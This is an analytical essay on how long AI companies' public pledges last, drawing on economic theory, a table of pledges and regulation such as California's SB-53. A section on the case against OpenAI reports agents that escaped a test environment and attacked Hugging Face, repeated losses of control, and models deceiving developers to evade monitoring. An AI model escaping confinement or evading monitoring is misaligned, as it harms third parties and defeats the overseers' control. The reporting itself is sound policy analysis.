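A promise is time-inconsistent if it is worth making now but will not be worth keeping later, even if nothing unexpected happens. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem for governments in 1977. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper for their Nobel Prize, gives one of their examples. A government wants nobody to settle in a storm-prone area because protecting it would cost too much, so it announces that it will not build defences there. But if people settle there anyway, the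 government will find it better to protect them. People foresee this, so they settle despite the announcement.

A company under criticism has a similar problem, because it gets most of the reward for a pledge before having to keep it. The problem can arise even if its managers were sincere when they made the pledge, since Kydland and Prescott's result doesn't depend on bad faith.

One way to make a promise credible is to change one's own future incentives. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is the limit. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else and will lose $5,000 by paying more than $16,000, any higher price would cost the buyer over $21,000 in total. The seller then has to take the limit seriously. Schelling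 applied the same reasoning to promises. The right to be sued lets a corporation borrow money, because lenders know they can go to court if it doesn't repay them.

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson compared such arrangements to the old practice of handing over a hostage to guarantee an agreement. A good hostage is worth a lot to the giver but little to the holder, who might otherwise look for an excuse to keep it (Parisi 2017). Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* includes a business example from the economist Benjamin Klein. A chain can make its franchisees rent their premises from it on short leases and pay for fittings they can't take with them. A franchisee who lets quality slip can lose both the lease and the fittings, which deters cheating if they are worth more than the franchisee would save by cheating.

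AI companies rarely hand over anything like this when they publish a pledge. They mostly stake their reputation, and Schelling pointed out that this works only if outsiders learn both what was promised and what happened afterwards. The condition for keeping a pledge is therefore

G < p × L,

where G is the company's gain from breaking the pledge, p is the chance that outsiders detect the breach, and L is what the company loses if they do. Baron and Diermeier's inequality has no p, because it assumes that activists can see whether the company has conceded.

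Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has promised not to sell a product to police. Police sales would earn it $10 million, outsiders would have an 80 percent chance of noticing, and the scandal would cost it $50 million. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 50 = $40 million, so the company keeps its promise. Two years later, reporters have lost interest and the chance of detection has fallen to 30 percent. The expected penalty is now $15 million, which is still more than the company would gain. Then a police force offers a contract that raises the gain to $25 million, and the company breaks its promise. If reporters had still been watching as closely, the expected penalty would have been $40 million and the company would have turned the contract down.

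A company that announces its departure, as Axon did, sets p to 1, so it must expect L to be fairly small or think that being open will reduce it. L is seldom zero. Writing about Anthropic's decision to drop its pause, Zvi argued that walking back a promise hurts a company even when the promise was not a hard commitment and the company has a strong reason. But L can be lower when other news dominates. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* noted that Anthropic's change was overshadowed by news of its fight with the Pentagon.

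### When nobody decides to break the rule

The inequality models a company as one person comparing costs, but large companies often depart from their own rules without anyone making that comparison. Researchers call this decoupling. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, defines it as a gap between an organisation's stated principles and its daily practices.

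Sociologists developed the idea in the 1970s, partly by studying schools and hospitals. These organisations win support by having the rules and departments that outsiders expect. Following every rule closely would get in the way of the work, so they display the rules, let staff do what is practical, and avoid inspections that would expose the difference. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* adds that the gap between rules and practice can also start with staff, when their roles are unclear or their incentives conflict with the principle.

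Decoupling describes Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200 better than the inequality does. Microsoft had a principle against mass surveillance, but it did not read its cloud customers' data, and for three years nobody there seems to have applied the principle to the cloud business.

Amazon may have a similar gap. In November 2026 the Guardian reported on leaked documents about an Israeli military department that had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 for analysis with Rekognition. According to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, the documents don't show that the software determined any particular arrest, and Amazon's cloud division said it couldn't see customers' workloads. Amazon's moratorium covers police use, so it probably doesn't apply to an army. But if Amazon can't see what its customers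 do, it would also have trouble noticing if a police force broke the moratorium, though it can still refuse accounts and permissions.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work inside companies, argues that employees often have a lot of discretion in interpreting internal policy and can use it to put a symbolic commitment into practice. A pledge that depends on such people is vulnerable when they leave, as most of Axon's ethics board did.

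### The pledges side by side

The table lists 16 pledges that companies made under criticism, then four other commitments for comparison. "None known" means no departure had become public by early December 2026.

| Pledge | Start | First departure | Pressure to depart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: keep patient data apart from Google products | 2016 | September 2019 | Google's plans for a health unit | Kept by narrow reading |
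| Google: Duplex will identify itself | May 2018 | None known | People hang up on bots | Kept |
| Google: no AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks norms | June 2018 | February 2025 | Defence demand, rivals, new government | Reversed |
| Axon: no face matching on body cameras "at this time" | June 2019 | December 2025 | Requests from police | Weakened |
| IBM: no general purpose facial recognition | June 2020 | Summer 2023 | £54.7 million Home Office contract | Kept by narrow reading |
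| Amazon: moratorium on police use of facial recognition | June 2020 | By 26 June 2020 | Police and FBI interest | Weakened |
| Microsoft: no facial recognition sales to US police | June 2020 | None known | Police buying from others | Kept |
| Meta: move away from broad face identification | November 2021 | None known by June 2026 | Market for smart glasses | Kept |
| Meta: be public about intended uses | November 2021 | January 2026 | Market for smart glasses | Kept by narrow reading |
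| Ring: no police requests for video in its app | January 2024 | April 2025 | New focus on crime | Reversed |
| OpenAI: release former staff from non-disparagement terms | May 2024 | None known | Former staff opposing its restructuring | Kept |
| OpenAI: nonprofit stays in control | May 2025 | None known | Investors wanting a restructuring | Kept |
| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for minors | October 2025 | None known | Loss of users, cost of age checks | Kept |
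| X: Grok account will not undress real people | January 2026 | Within days | Grok's appeal as a less restricted chatbot | Kept by narrow reading |
| OpenAI: surveillance limits in its Pentagon contract | March 2026 | None known | Pentagon demand for all lawful uses | Untested |
| OpenAI: data-centre compact | November 2026 | None known | Construction and power costs | Untested |
| *Comparison:* Microsoft, no mass surveillance of civilians | Over 20 years ago | 2022 | Israeli military business | Reversed in practice, restored in 2025 |
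| *Comparison:* OpenAI, no military use | Before 2024 | By January 2024 | Defence work | Reversed |
| *Comparison:* Anthropic, pause if safeguards are not ready | September 2023 | October 2024 | Rival developers | Weakened, then reversed |
| *Comparison:* Anthropic, two limits on military use | By January 2026 | None known | Pentagon threats | Kept |

### Cost, rivals and politics

Pledges that required little sacrifice have mostly lasted. Duplex's announcement takes a few seconds, OpenAI gave up little by releasing former staff, Character.AI said that under a tenth of its users were minors, and Microsoft had no American police customers to lose. Google's weapons promise and Anthropic's pause could have required far more, and both companies have dropped them. The clearest exception is Ring, which gave up little more than a request form and still brought police requests back within 15 months.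 Anthropic, however, kept its two military limits despite threats to billions of dollars of revenue. The cost of a pledge can also rise over time. Microsoft's police pledge cost it almost nothing in 2020 but costs it more now that facial recognition is a larger business.

Competition between AI developers probably shortened the life of Anthropic's pause. Jared Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge Amid Threats*. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this reasoning with two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. From one starting point, and under a condition on how heavily the firms discount the future, the only equilibrium is for both to race forever, so neither can do better by slowing down alone.

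But rivals' conduct explains much less outside that race. Microsoft did not sell facial recognition to American police departments, though specialist companies did. Google's Duplex kept telling people it was automated while Bland AI sold bots that could deny being bots. Axon began testing face matching even though its closest rival was holding back. A developer that pauses may fear falling permanently behind, which matters more than losing a customer to a rival.

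Political climate seems to matter too. Five of the eight known departures from the backlash pledges came after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Meta planned in an internal memo to take advantage of a distracting political environment. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said in Axios that companies had once broadly prohibited military work, but that this had changed. However, AI also became much more capable and profitable in those years, and one of the five departures was a police trial in Canada. Amazon narrowed its moratorium much earlier, in June 2020, barely a month after the protests that prompted it began. Companies also made five of the 16 pledges after January 2025, so they were still responding to critics.

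### Wording, visibility and end dates

Precise wording is a weaker predictor than one might expect. It fits the cases of Microsoft, which named a product, a type of customer and a country, and Character.AI, which named an age and a date. Vague terms such as IBM's "general purpose" and Google's "principal purpose" gave both companies room to argue about what they had promised. Even a specialist, Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts, missed the limit in IBM's wording and understood the company to be giving up making and selling facial recognition altogether.

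Google kept its promise to make sure Duplex was "appropriately identified", even though the wording was very vague. Some precise pledges failed because they specified the wrong thing. X's pledge named the Grok account but not the Grok app, and Ring's named only one tool. Amazon's terms of service were more exact than its blog post, but also weaker. Schelling observed that someone who wants to give way looks for "a rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment". A pledge that names the result people care about, such as police not getting face matching, leaves less room for this than one that names a product.

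Making a pledge easy to check raises p, and Duplex is the best example, since every call has a witness. Meta removed its face-recognition code a day after reporters found it. But although outsiders have to see a breach to punish it, they may not punish the ones they see, and some companies have departed from their pledges publicly. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) describes how Google released a model without the safety document it had promised governments. A week after telling Fortune that the document was "forthcoming", Google still hadn't published it. Grok's failures and Axon's trial were also public.

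The table also understates how useful visibility is, because a pledge marked "kept" may have been broken without the public knowing. Microsoft's promise about American police may count as kept because Microsoft honoured it, or only because a breach would be hard to find. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form others can verify, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

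An end date or condition can make a pledge more or less likely to last, depending on what happens by default. Amazon's one-year term forced it to choose again in 2021, while Microsoft's ban continues until a national law passes. Axon, whose pledge applied "at this time", decided for itself when that time was over. A condition can also make a promise almost empty. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* criticises Anthropic's 2026 proposal to slow down only if its frontier competitors verifiably do the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because, it argues, one of them never will. This may be too pessimistic, since a conditional offer can help start an agreement, but the proposal does very little as a restraint on Anthropic alone. Having no end date doesn't guarantee that a pledge will last, as Google's weapons promise shows.

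### Acts, contracts and staff

OpenAI's written releases to former employees are the only act in the table that a company could not reverse alone, and that promise has held. Meta and Ring could rebuild what they had removed. These cases fit Williamson's theory that a promiser must give up something it can't easily take back, but one clear success is weak evidence.

Pledges that someone outside the company could enforce have tended to last. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can act if OpenAI's nonprofit loses control, and former staff can rely on their releases in court. Anthropic's two limits were part of its terms with the Pentagon, so the Pentagon had to ask the company to remove them. DeepMind's promise fits this pattern only partly, because hospitals could have refused the transfer to Google and all but one allowed it.

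A contract helps a pledge last only if the party entitled to enforce it knows of the breach and wants to stop it. Microsoft's terms of service let it enforce its surveillance rule against Unit 8200, but it did nothing until journalists told it what was happening. Google's Nimbus contract worked against its pledge, because it barred Google from cutting off particular Israeli agencies.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI companies can't credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement, even if they are sincere, because shareholders may press them to cut corners. This claim is too strong for cheap promises like Duplex's. Anthropic is also a counterexample, since it resisted great pressure over its military limits before any court had protected it. The table does give the argument some support for expensive promises in general. But external enforcement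 can also disappear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that a 2023 federal order requiring developers of powerful models to share safety information did not survive the change of government.

Organised staff have been better at winning pledges than at preserving them. Google's employees won the 2018 weapons promise, and OpenAI's helped to get better surveillance terms in 2026. But about 1,000 signatures did not stop Google's classified Pentagon deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes asking many senior people to act over several months. Nearly all declined. One exception was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026) reports that a workers' group at Amazon started an internal petition after the Rekognition report,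 demanding that the company stop selling facial recognition to Israel. It is too early to know whether the petition will work. Several pledges that were kept, including Duplex's and Character.AI's, had no known staff campaign behind them.

### Pledges that have not ended yet

In January 2025, this table would have listed Google's weapons promise as kept for six and a half years. In November 2025, it would have listed Axon's as kept for roughly as long. Microsoft's police pledge is now about six and a half years old, and in February 2027 it will be as old as Google's was when it ended.

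Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, because they know only that those patients survived at least that long. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, such observations are called censored. Leaving them out makes average survival look too short. The eight backlash pledges with known departures lasted about three years on average before the company departed from them, but that average leaves out the Duplex pledge, which has lasted more than eight and a half years. Counting every standing pledge as a permanent success makes pledges look too durable. The right entry for Duplex is "at least eight and a half years", and for OpenAI's data-centre compact it is "at least one month".

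Statistical methods can handle censored observations, but normally only if we know whether each pledge has ended. Some pledges in the table may have ended already without our knowing. Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance, for example, would have looked intact until August 2025, about three years after Unit 8200 began storing calls.

The sample also can't support a percentage for each feature, such as "legally binding pledges are 80 percent likely to last." It is much too small, since nine yes-or-no features can combine in 512 ways and there are only 16 backlash pledges, four of them from OpenAI. The features overlap too. Duplex's announcement is cheap for the company and easy to check, while OpenAI's releases are cheap, irreversible and legally binding, so these cases can't show how much each feature contributed. Journalists made most of the cases famous, often because something went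 wrong. And a clause is easier to judge vague once we know the company used it to get out of its pledge.

### Were the durable pledges just the ones nobody wanted to break?

Low cost and outside enforcement have the strongest support as predictors, because both fit the theory and most of the cases. Visibility has the next strongest. Google made its Duplex and weapons promises within a month of each other in 2018, under the same leadership, and has kept only the Duplex promise, which cost little and was easy to check. This is the closest example in the table to a controlled comparison, though the two promises also differed in subject and in who wanted them broken.

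A sceptic could object that being easy to keep doesn't make a pledge good. If a company keeps only the promises it has no wish to break, outsiders can't judge its reliability from how long those promises last. This is largely right for several cases. OpenAI had little to gain from silencing former staff again after the scandal, and Google's record on Duplex is almost no evidence of how it would treat a promise that hurt its business.

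The objection becomes circular, however, if the only evidence that a company wanted to break a pledge is that it did. A fair test needs signs of temptation that don't depend on the outcome, such as a contract on offer, an earlier plan or a product in development. OpenAI had already announced a plan to end nonprofit control, and billions of dollars of investment depended on a restructuring. Meta had written the software to recognise strangers. The Pentagon had told Anthropic the consequences of refusing. All three commitments were still in force when last checked, so some pledges lasted even though the companies wanted to break them.

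IBM, Axon, DeepMind and Google (on its weapons pledge) also had business reasons to break their pledges, and each departed at least from what the public had understood its pledge to mean. OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general, and Meta had already paid about $2 billion to settle claims under state biometric laws. IBM, Axon and Google had no comparable outside check on their pledges, and DeepMind's only check was the hospitals. Anthropic is the exception to this pattern, because its leaders refused before any court had protected the company. Outside enforcement therefore seems to help pledges last, even allowing for the low cost of keeping some of them, though seven cases are too few to establish how much.

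## What can hold a company to a safety promise it no longer wants to keep?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, allows the state to fine a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety framework.

### California's act

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards it will apply and its use of outside testers.

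The act lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, which the state can then enforce. A company can change its rules without anyone's permission, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when the act was already in force, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and published its reasons.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company covered, the maximum is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Fines for several violations would add up, and the publicity might cost more than the fine, but $1 million alone would not deter a company with a large contract at stake.

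The act may do more to help the state detect breaches. Developers must publish a report with each new model, send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The act also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

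Employees who work on critical safety risks can report concerns to the attorney general. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their being punished, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

Two gaps weaken the act. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to answer opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Federal contracts also override the act where the two strictly conflict, so a military customer could obtain terms that a developer's framework would otherwise rule out.

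New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). No penalty under California's act is publicly known.

### The case against OpenAI

California has meanwhile gone to court under older laws. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. The agents ran on experimental OpenAI models that should have been confined to a test environment. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI while continuing to monitor the rest of the industry, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

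OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure conditions. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that those assurances were misleading and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a misleading assurance can violate it even if the company never made a formal pledge.

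According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. At that rate, one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe $1 million, the newer act's maximum for a single violation. Bonta also wants a court order, which could matter more because it would bind OpenAI in its future testing.

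Bonta may have had a practical reason to use the older laws, because the 2025 act may not have required OpenAI to report the attack to the state. Under the act, a critical safety incident normally involves death, injury or a catastrophe (serious harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage), but Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only in some circumstances.

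The investigation has already produced information that outsiders could not get. Xinhua reported that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Bonta complains that even under subpoena, the company mostly supplied public material and redacted messages.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Other laboratories' failures don't show whether OpenAI's own assurances were accurate, and no court has yet ruled on that question.

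Private groups can also sue under the same law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a San Francisco court to restrain OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, which may be an early obstacle. The nonprofits' evidence includes executives' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". If such statements help plaintiffs win, companies will have a reason to stop making them, and outsiders will find it harder to judge how much a safety promise matters.

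### Federal and European regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims anywhere in the United States, but it must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, a failing online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' data and then put the data up for sale. An AI company whose promise has become expensive is in nearly the same position.

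A safety framework is harder for the FTC to enforce, because few people choose a chatbot for its developer's policy on biological weapons. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it gets an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. The FTC has brought no publicly known case over a broken safety framework.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can show they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. According to Zhu, signatories must review their frameworks at least every 12 months, explain how and why each update changed them, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

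The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test models, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, and no fine is publicly known.

### Why a company can usually change its promise openly

California's act and the law on deception mostly test whether a company's conduct matches what it has told people. A company that no longer wants to keep a promise can remove a mismatch by changing either its conduct or its public statements, and changing the statements is usually easier.

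Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing any model that scores above 50 on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and a new model scores 60. Releasing it would break the framework and expose the company to a fine. But the company could raise the limit to 70 on Monday, publish its reasons the same day and release the model on Tuesday. This would probably comply with California's requirements to follow the framework and justify changes to it, as long as the reasons were not misleading.

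European law makes a safety promise harder to abandon, because the duty to reduce serious risks comes from the law rather than from the company's own framework. A developer could rewrite that framework and still be in breach if the new safeguards were inadequate. How much protection is enough will depend on the AI Office, which has barely begun enforcing the rules.

American consumer law also has a limited exception for people who relied on the old promise. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, for applying a rewritten privacy policy to data it had collected under the old one. Someone who might be harmed by a future AI model usually can't point to a particular bargain, as a customer who has handed over data can.

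The duty to give reasons at least gives critics something to examine, but so far it has not clearly made revisions easier to follow. By Zhu's strict measure, developers failed to identify 60 percent of material changes in revisions before California's act took effect and 67 percent afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, however. Anthropic now keeps a list of changes to the separate document it wrote for legal compliance, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list.

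### Trackers and assessors

The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Zhu also saved each framework with a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file does. The hashes revealed nine unmarked replacements like the one Meta made in March 2025. Two of the nine included material changes.

Trackers impose no penalty beyond bad publicity, and a company that leaves its policy alone and ignores it will pass every check.

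Outsiders can see more when they work inside a company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access much like its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

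OpenAI followed a month later with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that each organisation would work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These assessors have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to. An examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't opt out of being examined. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and neither announcement is known to give assessors the power to stop a release. An assessor who studies one set of risks may also never see a company break its promise about another.

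Even so, assessors could make a breach much more likely to become public. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the July attack, and OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of them. An assessor with access and the right to publish might have noticed earlier, if their remit included monitoring. Both arrangements are too recent to show whether an assessor would publish something that seriously embarrassed its host company.

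### Four executives call for a slower pace

A company may give up a safety promise because its rivals never made one. A joint promise could solve that problem, and on 12 September 2026 the leaders of four competing laboratories seemed to be moving towards one. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Dario Amodei published an essay that day arguing that developers must pace the most advanced models. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

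They faced plenty of criticism. The Hugging Face attack was recent, congressional elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Agreeing that an industry should slow down does not commit a company to slowing down. The most definite commitment that day was Altman's statement that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, which had a date and a real cost but did not limit any model.

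David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour established companies. Amodei had argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China's, or Chinese projects would overtake them.

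International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also privately discussing a joint safety body. The body might set checkpoints that developers would have to pass as their models became more capable.

The White House chose a looser arrangement. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, allow independent audits and give their boards oversight, but none of these commitments sets a pace for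 AI development.

The White House's safety accord with major AI developers carries no legal penalty for signatories, and Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Federal legislation could follow, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

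### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Six days after the executives' statements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the executives' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). American antitrust law restricts such agreements because companies that jointly hold back a product can leave customers with worse choices or higher prices.

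The subscribers will probably have to show that the companies agreed on something. Four executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of that. A signed deal with a speed limit and penalties would be much stronger evidence. It would also be a much better safety promise, so the features that would make a joint pledge believable also increase its legal risk.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify for companies which discussions are safe, but it would not necessarily protect them from private lawsuits.

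### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested more specifically that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

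Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage has N words and the model gave the first correct word a probability of p₁, the second p₂ and so on, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Because perplexity falls as models improve, a limit would be a minimum that no laboratory's model could go below without better safeguards.

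Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model better at skills such as hacking without making it better at predicting text. A company could then keep to the limit while its models became more dangerous, much as X restricted the Grok account but not the Grok app.

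The features that seemed to help earlier pledges last give a mixed picture of these three initiatives.

| | September statements | White House accord | OpenAI's proposed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | No speed, date or measure | Four kinds of control, with no required result | Could be a number, but nobody has agreed on one |
| Cost of keeping it | Nothing as worded; very high if the companies really slowed down | Staff and auditors | Very high once a model reaches a limit |
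| What outsiders can see | Releases, but not most internal training | Little unless companies publish the audits | Perplexity figures, if someone independent measures them |
| Legal force | None, and already the subject of a lawsuit | None | None yet |

The September statements are too vague to count as pledges to slow down. The accord is a pledge, but it has not been tested so far. It requires so little of companies that they may well keep it, but keeping it would show little about whether they would give up a valuable model. OpenAI's limits would be the most valuable if laboratories adopted them, but also the hardest to keep.

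A company could go further by writing a limit into its own framework, without waiting for its rivals to agree or for an antitrust waiver. California's attorney general could then enforce that limit for as long as it stayed in the framework.

### The case for letting promises change

A fixed rule can become wrong as knowledge grows. For example, if laboratories had bound themselves to a perplexity limit several years ago, they might now be tracking the wrong measure. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes a wider dilemma in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. The report defends California's approach of letting companies design their own safeguards while the state checks their claims. Two of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, though that doesn't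 make its argument wrong.

A safety promise can be open to change without letting the company weaken it alone. Before weakening a rule, a developer could publish the exact old and new wording, give its reasons and get an outside body's consent. It could tighten the rule without consent. If a test turned out to be useless, the company would show why and propose a replacement. California currently requires companies to give reasons, but lets them do so after the change and doesn't require consent. OpenAI already works under a stricter arrangement, because it has to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

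An outside body whose consent is required might be slow or badly informed, or might come to depend on the company for money and access. In an emergency, such as an attack that requires replacing a safeguard, the company might need to act first and seek approval within days.

A company that expects to need permission later may also start with a weaker promise. California's act already gives developers some reason to do this, because the state can fine them for breaking a precise rule but would struggle to show they had broken a vague one. Companies would gain less from vagueness if they also faced a legal minimum they couldn't write themselves, like European law's duty to reduce serious risks.
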